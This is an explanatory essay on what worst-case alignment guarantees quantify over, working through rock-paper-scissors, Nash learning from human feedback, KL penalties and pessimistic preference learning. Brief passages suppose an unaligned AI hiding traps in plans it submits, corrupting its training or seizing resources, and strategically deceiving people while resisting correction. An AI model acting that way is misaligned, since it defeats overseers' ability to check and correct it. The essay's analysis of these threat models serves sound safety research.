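# What worst-case alignment guarantees quantify over

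## The parts of a worst-case guarantee

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, a worst-case guarantee is a statement that a system achieves at least a certain level of performance against every member of some set. This set is the guarantee's comparison class, and its members may be rival systems, inputs that an attacker has altered, or opponents in a debate. Unlike an average, a worst-case guarantee does not let good performance on most of the set make up for bad performance on the rest. Papers tend to describe the set as "any policy" or "any attack", but "any" covers only what the mathematics or the experiment included, which can be much less than a reader would suppose.

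### When an average is too little

Suppose a chat model reliably refuses harmful requests, except on a rare kind of prompt that turns up about once in a hundred million. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, use this case to show how little a test can reveal. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none of these and give the model a perfect score. A deployment of ten billion prompts will contain about a hundred, and the model's average score will be nearly perfect despite those failures.

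Whether rare failures matter depends on how much harm one failure can do. *Low stakes alignment*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, defines a situation as low-stakes if nobody cares much about any small number of decisions, because developers can gather new data and retrain the system before anything irreversible happens. The formal version uses three quantities: ρ, the most harm a single decision can do; k, the number of decisions that pass before retraining catches up; and T, the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to no more than about ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the loss per decision shrinks towards zero as T grows, so good average performance is enough. But the bound is only useful while ρk, the harm possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If a system could corrupt its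 training process or seize resources from humans within a few decisions, ρk is no longer small, and good average performance is not enough.

An alternative to ruling out rare failures is to estimate how likely they are. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a bad output, then extrapolated from the highest of these probabilities to much larger numbers of prompts. In their misuse tests, the forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. These forecasts are useful, but they assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts. Even if they do, the scores don't reflect kinds of prompt too rare to appear in the test. On real user prompts marked as toxic, Schwarzer and Niekum found that the method under-predicted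 the risk for all eleven language models they tried. The adversaries in the misuse tests also did not adapt to the model. Someone searching for the one bad prompt in a hundred million isn't sampling at random, so the prompt's rarity gives much less protection.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

An opponent who searches is one reason for worst-case thinking, but there are others, and people mix them up. Buck Shlegeris separates six of them in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, and they don't all require the same kind of evidence.

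The first part is an opponent that searches. Ten smart people who check an unaligned AI's plans for hidden traps will probably miss the trap it picks. Harmful plans are a small part of all possible plans, but this doesn't make the checkers safer, because the AI selects for harmful plans.

Shlegeris contrasts this with a process that picks from a mostly bad space without wanting anything bad. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a neural network's weights, is not trying to produce a dangerous model. It may still produce one, if most of the models it can reach are dangerous. But here frequency is what counts: if half of the reachable models were aligned, the odds would be even. (Shlegeris admits to having confused these two cases until shortly before writing the post.)

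A third reason comes from cryptography. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though usually nobody is listening, because a scheme that is secure under this assumption is also secure in every milder situation. The remaining reasons mostly concern where to spend effort. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe below one half may do the most good by preparing for worlds that are worse than expected. A hundred failures that are each unlikely may be worth preventing individually. People's plans are also generally too optimistic. Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris credits, reduces the list to two questions: when to believe that things will go badly, and when to work on the worlds where they do.

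A bound that holds for every member of a class is the right tool against an opponent who searches for failures, provided the class contains everything that opponent can find. It is unsuitable, or at least wasteful, for gradient descent, where an estimate of how common bad models are would be more informative. A cryptographer can deliberately choose a class that includes more than is likely to occur.

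Christiano's own research takes the cryptographer's approach. *My research methodology* describes a search for a training algorithm for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in "egregious misalignment", meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. This is a higher bar than working in practice, but Christiano thinks it may be easier to study, because one failure story rules out an algorithm and toy cases count. Christiano put the chance of finding such an algorithm at 25–50%. The method's weakness, which Christiano concedes, is that nobody has said exactly what makes a story plausible. When every algorithm seems to fail, the method lets researchers add an assumption about the world and discard the stories that violate it. This removes members from the comparison class, and here Christiano does so openly.

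### Policies, win rates and games

The mathematics starts with a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible response in each situation. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) treats a language model as a policy that maps each prompt to a probability distribution over responses. For example, a model might answer a question "yes" nine times in ten and "no" otherwise. Its support on that prompt, the set of responses with probability above zero, consists of "yes" and "no".

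Developers often train a model with a penalty for differing from a reference policy, the model that training starts from. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which for one prompt is the sum, over responses y, of p(y) · log(p(y)/r(y)), where p is the trained policy and r is the reference. If the reference answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, a policy that always answers "yes" has a divergence of log 2, about 0.69. A policy that ever answers "maybe" has an infinite divergence, because r("maybe") is zero. So a penalty with any positive weight rules out every policy that sometimes gives a response the reference never gives.

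The win rate of one policy against another is the probability that a random rater prefers the first policy's response when both respond to a randomly drawn prompt, with a tie counted as one half. If raters prefer the first policy's response in 60 of 100 comparisons, with no ties, its win rate is about 0.6. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, proved that every evaluation that respects both the preferences and the frequencies in pairwise comparison data is some form of win rate. Their definition includes a distribution of prompts and a particular opponent, and a figure like "60%" is meaningless without both. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) likewise treats the reference policy as the opponent, and adds that estimating the win rate requires preference data covering the responses being compared.

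The choice of opponent does not change which policy is best if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a numerical score and the difference between two scores determines how often raters prefer one to the other. Zhang and Ranganath show that the same policy then has the highest win rate against every opponent. Real preferences can be cyclic, however. Pásztor and colleagues give the classic example of three equal groups of raters, who rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A policy that always answers A therefore wins two thirds of the time against one that always answers B, but only one third of the time against one that always answers C. Preference learning has borrowed from game theory because of such cycles, which resemble rock-paper-scissors with less decisive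 wins.

Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) scores a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. Scoring them as 1, one half and 0 instead expresses the same game in win rates.

A player who must announce a move first will always lose (a payoff of 0), and a player who hears the other's move first will always win (a payoff of 1). Announcing first is no longer a disadvantage if players may randomize and announce only their probabilities. Playing each move a third of the time guarantees an expected payoff of one half, whatever the other player does, and the other player can do the same. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that order stops mattering in this way in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, a result known as the minimax theorem. The best expected payoff a player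 can guarantee by committing first to a randomized strategy equals the best available when the other player commits first, and this payoff is called the value of the game.

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, extended the idea to any number of players. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose uniformly at random. The proof relies on randomization because it requires that any mixture of two best replies be available and also be a best reply. Nash noted that for two-player zero-sum games, the existence of an equilibrium is equivalent to von Neumann's theorem, and all equilibria give a player the same expected payoff. In other games, a player's expected payoff can differ between equilibria.

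Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the value of the game minus what the policy earns against its best response, the opponent that hurts it most. In rock-paper-scissors, where the value is one half, "always rock" earns 0 against paper, so its exploitability is one half. Testing a policy against a single opponent can badly understate its exploitability. In Leduc poker, a small poker variant used as a test, an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning lost 0.72 per game to a near-equilibrium player, but would have lost 2.39 per game to the best opponent, averaged over the two seats.

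### The general form

The guarantees that alignment papers offer mostly fit one sentence:

> There is a policy p such that, for all q in Q, the payoff of p against q is at least v − ε.

Q is the comparison class. A careful paper names it. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) writes the equilibrium condition with a "for all" over two explicit sets, which contain every Markov policy, that is, every policy that reacts only to the current state of the game. Opponents with a memory are outside the sets. (In that setting the omission is harmless, because memory gains an opponent nothing against a policy that has none.)

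The payoff defines what counts as doing well. A bound on the win rate covers only what raters notice and prefer, not harm that they miss. The bound v is also only a floor, so two policies with the same guarantee can perform quite differently against the opponents they actually meet. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026) compares different equilibrium strategies for Kuhn poker, a three-card game. Against a best-responding opponent, they all earned about −1/18, differing by at most 0.00014. Against a fixed opponent who folded too often, their earnings depended on which equilibrium the training had selected.

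The order of "there is" and "for all" also matters. Swapping them gives the much weaker claim that for every opponent, some policy does well against it. In rock-paper-scissors, each fixed move has a reply that beats it, but no single policy beats all three. The minimax theorem shows that the two orders give the same value as long as both sides may use any mixture of their moves.

The guarantee also depends on what q sees before it acts. In the game that Pásztor and colleagues set up, one policy answers first and the other sees that actual answer, whereas a standard "Stackelberg" follower would see only the first policy's probabilities. When the second player sees the answer, the uniform player's guarantee in rock-paper-scissors drops from one half to zero, and the first player gains nothing from randomizing (leaving aside any KL penalties). This can be described as enlarging Q, because the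 class of rules that can use the opponent's answer includes all the rules that ignore it.

The slack, ε, allows for any gap left by the proof or the training. In a two-player zero-sum game, it is easy to interpret because a policy with slack ε guarantees at least the game's value minus ε. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that in other games, an approximate equilibrium can have very different payoffs from an exact one.

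Finally, the bound may hold for each input or only on average over inputs. The objective in Pásztor and colleagues, like most in preference learning, takes the worst case over opponents but the average over prompts. Combined with slack, this allows complete failure on some prompts. If v is one half and ε is 0.01, a policy can win half the time on 98% of prompts and never win on the other 2%, and its average of 0.49 still meets the bound. Total failure on one prompt in a hundred million would lower the average by only five billionths. A guarantee of this form can therefore be true and tight but have no bearing on the failures that made people want guarantees.

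### One policy, several guarantees

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of how Q affects v. The table shows the win rate each policy guarantees as the opponent's permitted moves grow from rock alone to all three, with ties counted as half a win.

| Policy | Rock only | Rock and scissors | All three moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always paper | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock 2/3, paper 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
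| Each move 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The same policy, "always rock", counts as winning half the time against opponents limited to rock, and always loses to paper once opponents may play it. No entry can rise from left to right in any game, because the guaranteed payoff is a minimum over Q, and adding members to a set never raises its minimum. The best guarantee that any policy can offer cannot rise either, and here it falls from 1 to 2/3 to 1/2.

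The third row is the most worrying. Mixing rock and paper two to one is optimal against opponents who never play paper, and it secures more against them than the uniform policy does. But a researcher who proved this bound and wrote "against any opponent" would be reporting 2/3 for a policy that secures 1/6 in the full game. A guarantee can also weaken gradually. If opponents may play paper at most a tenth of the time, "always rock" still secures 0.45. How much a guarantee loses outside its class of opponents depends on how the class grows, which the original theorem usually doesn't cover.

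### Three kinds of restriction

One part of a worst-case guarantee restricts which alternatives are allowed. Examples are a bound on how far an attacker may alter an input and the support of a reference policy.

A guarantee can also restrict the family that opponents come from. A player who repeats rock, paper, scissors in a fixed cycle wins half the time in the long run, as the uniform policy does, against any opponent whose move probabilities stay the same every round. But an opponent who remembers the last round and has spotted the pattern beats the cycle every time. Both kinds of opponent may play all three moves, and they differ only in how they choose among them. Neural networks of a given size are also a family in this sense.

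The last restriction is on computation. If a cipher with a short secret key generates the moves instead of the cycle, an opponent with unlimited computing power can try every key against the moves so far, find the one that fits, and win from then on. If the cipher is sound, an opponent with an ordinary computer does no better than chance. A legal winning strategy exists, so the guarantee depends on no opponent being able to find it in time. Using debate between AI systems to check their answers raises the same issue, because some of the guarantees depend on how much the debaters can compute.

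Limits on computation also affect the people who test a guarantee. Computing an exact best response requires a pass through the whole game, and two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10^160 decision points. Timbers and colleagues therefore trained an opponent to approximate the best response. The amount such an opponent wins is a lower bound on exploitability, and how close the bound is depends on the method. In a simplified version of the game, their opponent won 69% of what a perfect one would win against a player who always calls, while an older search method won 99%. Against a player who moves at random, the trained opponent won 99% and the older method won 65%. A tester using only one of these methods would have underestimated one player's exploitability by about a third.

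## Nash learning from human feedback: "preferred over any competing policy"

Developers usually train chat models on human preferences by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect comparisons between pairs of responses, fit a reward model that scores each response, and then train the chat model to produce responses with high scores. Scores cannot represent cyclic preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proposes looking for a Nash equilibrium instead. The abstract describes the goal as a policy that consistently generates responses preferred over those of "any competing policy". But the paper's theorems concern a game with an added penalty, and how well the claim holds for ordinary win rates depends on how far the competitor is from the model that training started from.

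### The game without a penalty

The method starts with a preference model, a neural network that takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Developers train it on human comparisons by supervised learning. Swapping the two responses turns a probability of 0.7 into 0.3, but the model doesn't score responses individually, so it can represent cyclic preferences. Averaging the model's probabilities over prompts and both policies' responses gives P(p ≻ q), the win rate of policy p against policy q.

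The objective is the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

> p\* maximizes, over all policies p, the minimum over all policies q of P(p ≻ q).

Both players choose from the same set, and any policy wins half the time against a copy of itself. By the minimax theorem, the value of the game is one half, so p\* wins at least half the time against every q. In this version "any policy" is accurate, provided that P is right and the optimization is exact, because the class contains every possible assignment of probabilities to responses.

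Munos and colleagues count a win rate of exactly one half as "preferred", so the equilibrium policy may only tie with its opponents, though none can beat it more than half the time. They give an example with three responses and three types of rater, each with one firm preference and otherwise indifferent. The first type always prefers y2 to y1, the second y1 to y3, and the third y3 to y2. If the types are equally common, the equilibrium plays each response a third of the time and ties with every opponent. If the first type is slightly rarer than the others, the equilibrium barely changes, but RLHF gives y1 the highest score and always answers y1, which loses about two thirds of the time to a policy that always answers y2.

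### The penalty and the algorithm

Munos and colleagues then change the game. Each player pays a penalty for departing from the reference policy, written μ, and the weight τ sets the size of the penalty:

> P_τ(p ≻ q) = P(p ≻ q) − τ·KL(p, μ) + τ·KL(q, μ)

"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" gives two reasons for staying close to μ. The preference model may be more accurate for responses like those μ produces, especially if it was trained on data μ generated, and sometimes it is essential to stay close to a policy that developers already know to be safe.

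Munos and colleagues also prove that, with the penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium for any positive τ. Without it there can be many. If raters are indifferent between two responses, for example, every mixture of the two is an equilibrium. The penalty removes this ambiguity because the KL divergence is strictly convex, so the penalty on a mixture of two different policies is smaller than the average of their penalties. When raters are indifferent between all responses, the only equilibrium is μ.

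Their algorithm, Nash-MD, finds this equilibrium by mirror descent, a standard optimization method that here works by multiplying probabilities. Each step has two parts:

1. Pull the current policy back towards μ by taking a geometric mixture of the two, in which each response gets a probability proportional to p_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ).
2. Multiply each response's probability by exp(η · w), where w is the response's win rate against that mixture, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.

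With a step size η of 2/(τ(t+2)) at step t, the policy after T steps satisfies

> KL(p\*, p_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T+1)),

where p\* now stands for the equilibrium of the regularized game. This is a bound on the last policy. Many older methods converge only on average, so a developer would have to store and mix all the policies along the way, which is expensive with language models.

Pinsker's inequality converts the bound on KL divergence into a bound on win rates: the last policy's win rate against any opponent is within 2/(τ√(T+1)) of the equilibrium's. At τ = 0.1, it takes about four million steps to guarantee a gap below one percentage point. Weakening the penalty to τ = 0.05 raises that to about sixteen million. Real runs may converge much faster than this worst case.

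Both the uniqueness result and the convergence bound are tabular. That is, they treat a policy as a table with a separately adjustable probability for every response to every prompt, and the algorithm reads its preference probabilities without error. For language models, Munos and colleagues use a gradient-based version and prove no convergence result for it. It builds the geometric mixture one token at a time, which gives a different distribution from the one in the theorem, and they leave the difference to future work. (A neural network also can't represent every table, which shrinks the class of policies in a way of its own.)

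Their experiment covers a much smaller class still. They fine-tuned models to summarize Reddit posts and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, compare 14 models in pairs: the starting model, one RLHF model and twelve variants of Nash learning. The best, a Nash-MD model, beat each of the other 13, with win rates of 53% or more. But every other model was either the starting model or fine-tuned from it, and none had been trained specifically against the winner. One variant was trained specifically against the starting model and beat it 94% of the time, while the RLHF model beat it 99% of the time. That variant's training included the KL penalty and used a different judge, which may explain the gap. So a model trained to beat a particular opponent may still be far from the strongest one against it. Munos and colleagues meant the experiment to illustrate the method and do not claim that it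 shows superiority.

### What remains of the win rate

Raters compare responses and know nothing of the KL penalty, so the guarantee that matters to them is about P and not P_τ. It follows in two lines. The regularized game is symmetric, so p\* earns at least one half against every opponent q once penalties are counted:

> P(p\* ≻ q) − τ·KL(p\*, μ) + τ·KL(q, μ) ≥ 1/2

Moving the penalties to the other side gives the raw win rate:

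> P(p\* ≻ q) ≥ 1/2 + τ·KL(p\*, μ) − τ·KL(q, μ)

If q is no farther from μ than p\* is, as measured by KL divergence, p\* is still guaranteed to win at least half the time against q. These opponents form a ball around μ with radius KL(p\*, μ). Outside the ball, the guaranteed win rate falls by τ for each further unit of KL divergence. If q can give a response outside μ's support, KL(q, μ) is infinite and there is no bound. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point in general terms, stating that the equilibrium of the regularized game is no longer guaranteed to win at least 50% of the time against every competing policy. It lists Nash-MD among the methods that lack this guarantee.

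In the tabular setting, each prompt is independent of the others, so the inequality holds for each prompt separately, with the divergences measured on that prompt. If an opponent gives bizarre answers to one prompt, the bounds on the others are unaffected. This is better than the usual guarantee in preference learning, which only holds on average over prompts.

For opponents within μ's support, it is also possible to calculate how pessimistic the bound is. At the equilibrium, p\*(y) is proportional to μ(y)·exp(P(y ≻ p\*)/τ), and substituting this into the win rate turns the inequality into an equation:

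> P(p\* ≻ q) = 1/2 + τ·KL(p\*, μ) − τ·KL(q, μ) + τ·KL(q, p\*)

The last term is the slack. It is small for opponents similar to p\*. It can be large for an opponent that makes the same points as p\* in unusual wording. Such an opponent is far from both μ and p\*, so the last two terms mostly cancel. An opponent beats p\* when training made its responses much more likely, but still not likely enough.

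In language models the distances can be very large. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports an average KL divergence of 456.4 between two of Google's small chat models, Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it. Suppose that the smaller model is the reference and the larger one is the rival. The credit τ·KL(p\*, μ) can't exceed one half, because the bound also applies when the rival is μ itself, and no preference probability can exceed 1. The bound for the larger model is therefore at most 1 − 456.4τ, which guarantees nothing once τ reaches about 0.0022. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments on a multi-turn version of Nash learning that searched over six penalty weights, and the smallest, 0.0025, is above that threshold.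 The trained model could still beat such a rival, because the slack term may be just as large, but the theorem would give no reason to expect it to.

### An example with two responses

Suppose there is one prompt with two responses, y1 and y2. The reference policy gives y2 with probability 0.01, and raters prefer y2 to y1 90% of the time. The preferences have no cycles and raters disagree little. Without a penalty, the equilibrium policy gives y2 every time.

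If one policy plays y2 with probability x and its opponent with probability x′, the first has a win rate of 0.5 + 0.4(x − x′). The regularized equilibrium then satisfies

> x/(1 − x) = (0.01/0.99) · exp(0.4/τ).

So the equilibrium policy's odds are the reference policy's odds of 1 to 99 multiplied by a factor that depends on τ. The table shows how the equilibrium policy performs against an opponent that always answers y2.

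| Reference probability of y2 | τ | Equilibrium's probability of y2 | Guaranteed win rate against "always y2" | Actual win rate against "always y2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.968 | 49% | 49% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.355 | 14% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.069 | none | 13% |
| 0 | any above 0 | 0 | none | 10% |

At τ = 0.1, "always y2" beats the equilibrium 76% of the time, and at τ = 0.2, 87% of the time. If the reference policy never gives y2, the equilibrium never does either, and "always y2" wins 90% of the time. If raters also always preferred y2, the equilibrium would lose every comparison and still be the exact solution of the regularized game.

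A smaller penalty helps, but how small it has to be depends on μ. Holding "always y2" to a 51% win rate requires a τ of about 0.048 when μ gives y2 one time in a hundred, and about 0.023 when μ gives it one time in a million. When μ never gives y2, no positive τ is small enough.

### Moving the reference policy

Another remedy keeps the penalty but changes the reference policy. Liu and colleagues' algorithm solves the regularized game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. In the example with τ = 0.2, each round multiplies the odds of y2 by exp(2), or about 7.4. Over four rounds, the probability of y2 rises from 1% to 7%, 36%, 80% and then 97%, at which point "always y2" beats the resulting policy only 51% of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to an equilibrium of the original game if each round is solved exactly.

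Researchers working on game-playing systems use the same technique. *NashDreamer* (2026) contrasts two established algorithms for games with hidden information. One periodically resets its reference policy and converges to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, while the other keeps a fixed reference policy and its exploitability stays "bounded away from zero" however long it runs.

Resetting the reference policy recovers the 50% guarantee only within the support of the first reference policy. If μ gives y2 a probability of zero, multiplying it by 7.4 still gives zero in every round. Liu and colleagues define their class as the policies whose support lies within that of the initial model. Their abstract, however, refers to "any competing policy", and the restriction does not appear until the formal definition of the game.

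Their experiments with a language model are also narrower than the theorem. They fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, and it won more than half of its comparisons against each of the models trained by several competing algorithms. As in the summarization experiment, the opponents had also been produced by preference training, not optimized to beat the winner.

### How the wording travels

Ye and colleagues describe their objective as a policy that the KL-regularized preference oracle consistently prefers "over any competing LLMs". This description is accurate as long as it includes "KL-regularized". In their formal analysis, they restrict the policies considered, "without loss of generality", to those with the same support as the initial model.

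Restricting policies to the reference policy's support doesn't affect the search for the regularized equilibrium, since the infinite penalty already keeps both players inside that support. Lang and colleagues derive the same restriction instead of assuming it. They show that any equilibrium of their regularized game multiplies the reference probabilities by positive factors, so it has exactly the reference policy's support. But the restriction can greatly weaken a claim about what raters prefer, as the last row of the table shows, because the infinite penalty exists only in the training objective and doesn't apply to a rival developer who trains from a different model.

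Ye and colleagues note that when the penalty is small enough to be "roughly omitted", their policy has a raw win rate of at least 0.5 − ε, and they then describe it as consistently preferred "against any competing policies". But the minimum in their formula is still taken only over the same-support class. How small the penalty must be depends on how rare the rival's responses are under the initial model, and with a KL divergence in the hundreds it would have to be very small.

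In a summary of earlier work, Lang and colleagues shorten the claim further, describing the equilibrium that Nash-MD converges to as a policy "preferred over any other policy". They indicate the penalty only with the bracketed word "regularized", but their description is true only of the unregularized game.

*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a survey by Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), repeats the claim. It restricts the policies to those with the same support as the reference policy, cites Ye and colleagues for the unique equilibrium, and concludes that an aligned policy in this sense is "resistant to exploitation by competing policies". The survey claims the win rate of one half only for the unregularized game, but its conclusion covers both games. A reader who starts with the conclusion would not learn that the competing policies exclude any model that can produce a response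 the reference policy can't.

The same survey proposes the duality gap as a test. The gap is the most any policy in the class can earn against a given policy, minus the least the given policy can earn against any opponent in the class, with penalties included. Cai and colleagues call a small gap "a formal certificate of approximate alignment". In the two-response example at τ = 0.2, the equilibrium has a duality gap of zero, but "always y2" beats it 87% of the time.

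Without a penalty, requiring policies to have the same support as μ can also leave the class with no equilibrium. In the example, the unregularized equilibrium never answers y1, so its support is too small for it to belong to the class. No policy inside the class is an equilibrium, because each one loses to another that answers y1 slightly less often. Liu and colleagues avoid this by also admitting policies with smaller supports. However, their convergence theorem assumes an equilibrium that uses every response in the initial model's support. The example has no such equilibrium, though their algorithm still finds the correct one there.

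In an appendix, Munos and colleagues restrict the available policies to a set S and specify the set when they make their claim, calling one policy optimal against "any alternative policy in S". The restriction changes the result. Under Bradley–Terry preferences, when all policies are available, a single policy has the highest win rate against every opponent. Their example has three responses with scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and S contains only the policies that play the first exactly twice as often as the second. The policy in S with the highest average score plays the first response two thirds of the time and the second one third. It loses by 49 to 50 to "always the third", which is also in S. Over all policies, the best choice is "always the second", which is not in S.

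### Why researchers keep the penalty

One defence of the penalty in the two-response example is that P is only an estimate, and tends to be least accurate for responses the reference policy rarely gives. If raters compare pairs of responses drawn from μ, only about 2% of the pairs set y1 against y2, so 1,000 comparisons contain about 20 informative ones. If μ gave y2 one time in a million, there would almost certainly be none, and the network's 90% figure would be an extrapolation from other comparisons. An algorithm that relied on such a figure could produce a policy that real raters dislike. Ye and colleagues give this as a main reason for the penalty, noting that a preference model is "only locally accurate" and that human labellers are sometimes careless or unrepresentative.

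There is some evidence for this view. Lang and colleagues trained a simulated teacher to hold conversations with a simulated student. When the feedback concerned single turns, Nash-MD won only 37% of direct comparisons with RLHF. They conjecture that this happened because the single-turn preference model was very inaccurate, and Nash-MD optimized for its equilibrium while RLHF stayed closer to the reference policy.

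The other motive is to stay near a policy known to be safe, and this makes the raters' preference for the rival policy even less of an objection. Raters may prefer y2 because it is flattering or because they can't see what is wrong with it. A developer who worries about this wants a policy that doesn't always follow the raters' preferences, and will accept that it loses some comparisons.

These are good reasons to train with the penalty, but they don't widen the class of opponents that the guarantee covers. If anything they narrow it, because they imply that P can't be trusted far from μ, so even a correct bound on P would mean little there. They support the claim that the policy does about as well as or better than rivals near the reference policy, but how it compares with other rivals is unknown.

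The penalty is also a crude way to express doubt, because it depends on how far a response is from the reference policy, not on how much anyone knows about the response. Ten thousand direct comparisons between y1 and y2 would settle which one raters prefer, but at τ = 0.2 the equilibrium would still answer y2 only 7% of the time. Methods that measure what a fixed dataset covers address the doubt more directly. Ye and colleagues say the weight reflects how much one trusts the preference model, but add that in practice developers usually choose it by parameter search. Tuning then in effect sets the size of the ball in which the 50% guarantee holds.

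### A worst case over users

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) includes a worst-case result about Nash learning that concerns how badly a training method can serve its users on average, rather than how a policy compares with its rivals. In the paper's model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and compares responses by a Bradley–Terry rule based on those utilities, with a parameter β. The larger β is, the more reliably users choose the response they value more. At β = 5, a user who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

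The distortion of a method is the best average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect. The worst case ranges over all populations of users, all reference policies and all limits on the KL divergence from the reference policy. For Nash learning, Gölz and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, the distortion is at most

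> (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. At β = 5 it is about 2.5, so Nash learning secures at least 39% of the best achievable average utility. No method can guarantee more if each user supplies only one comparison, because very different populations can then produce identical data.

RLHF has higher worst-case distortion. Without a limit on KL divergence, the distortion is at least about β for large β, and at most of order β². With a limit, it can grow exponentially in β. It has no bound in terms of β if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently. The same results apply to direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model.

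The exponential case has three responses, a, b and c, and nearly all comparisons involve c. A large majority of users value c highly and a slightly, and a tiny minority value only b. Fitting the many comparisons with c makes the reward model rank b just above a. The reference policy almost never gives c, and the KL limit stops the trained policy from giving it much more often. That leaves a and b, and the trained policy gives b, which is nearly worthless to almost everyone.

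Nash learning avoids this because it compares whole policies. By definition, its policy wins at least half the time against every policy within the KL limit, including the one with the highest average utility. Win rates and average utilities can differ by at most a factor that depends on β, so that one comparison is enough to bound the distortion. The proof works for any limit that defines a closed and convex set of policies.

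This guarantee is in one way more useful than a win rate, because it measures how much users benefit, not just which of two responses they prefer. It holds whatever users want, as long as their choices follow the Bradley–Terry rule. But the benchmark is only the best policy within the KL limit. When developers use a penalty instead of a fixed limit, as they usually do, the guarantee covers only rivals no farther from the reference policy than the trained policy is. These are the same rivals against which the 50% win rate holds. They exclude any policy that gives a response the reference policy never gives, however much users would value that response.

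## Learning from a fixed preference dataset: opponents the data covers

The KL penalty in Nash learning does not depend on which responses raters have compared. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that assumes the worst about preferences the data does not determine. It guarantees a win rate only against opponents whose responses the data covers.

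### A worst case over preferences

A developer with a fixed dataset can't ask raters about new responses. Suppose raters compared A with B 1,000 times and chose A 700 times. Any preference function that gives A between about a 67% and 73% chance of being preferred to B fits this reasonably well. If nobody compared A with C, every value from 0 to 1 fits. A preference model will still output some number for A against C, and if that number is too high, training can exploit the error. Gupta and colleagues call this preference hacking.

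Their remedy starts with an uncertainty set F, which contains every preference function that fits the data nearly as well as the best-fitting one does. The policy then has to do well under all of them:

> maximize, over policies p, the minimum over opponents q in Q and preference functions f in F of f(p ≻ q),

where f(p ≻ q) is the win rate of p against q if f describes the raters. The guarantee now has two "for all"s, one over opponents and one over preference functions. If F contains the true preference function, the policy's real win rate is at least the resulting minimum against every opponent in Q. A looser standard of fit makes F more likely to contain the truth, but a larger F can only lower the guaranteed win rate, just as a larger Q can.

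Pessimism also makes the game asymmetric, because the minimum over F always uses the member of F that is worst for p. The best guaranteed win rate can therefore be much lower than one half.

### A response nobody compared

Gupta and colleagues show how badly this can fail in an example with three responses. Under every function in F, y1 always beats y2. The dataset has no comparisons involving y3, so F allows any value for y3 against the other two. There is no KL penalty, and the opponent may use all three responses.

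Suppose the policy answers y1 with probability a and y3 with probability b. Against an opponent that always answers y1, the policy ties when it answers y1 and, in the worst case, loses whenever it answers y3, so its win rate is a/2. By the same reasoning, its worst-case win rate against an opponent that always answers y3 is b/2. The policy can therefore guarantee at most the smaller of a/2 and b/2. Its best choice is to set both probabilities to one half, which guarantees a win rate of 1/4.

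So the pessimistic policy gives a response that nobody has ever evaluated half of the time. A policy that always answers y1, which the data covers, can beat it. If raters prefer y1 to y3 with probability 1/2 + γ, the win rate of "always y1" is

> ½ · ½ + ½ · (½ + γ) = ½ + γ/2,

which reaches 75% if y1 always beats y3. (Gupta and colleagues give the same formula but define γ as the whole probability of preferring y1 to y3. In that case the win rate would be 1/4 + γ/2. Their formula is right if γ is the margin over one half.)

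The guaranteed win rate falls as the number of unknown responses grows. If there are k of them, with all their comparisons open, then by the same reasoning the policy is spread evenly over y1 and the k unknowns, and the guaranteed win rate is 1/(2(k+1)). With 99 unknown responses, the policy gives y1 only 1% of the time and guarantees a win rate of 0.5%. If y1 is in fact better than all of them, "always y1" beats this policy 99.5% of the time. A language model has far more than 99 possible responses that no rater has seen.

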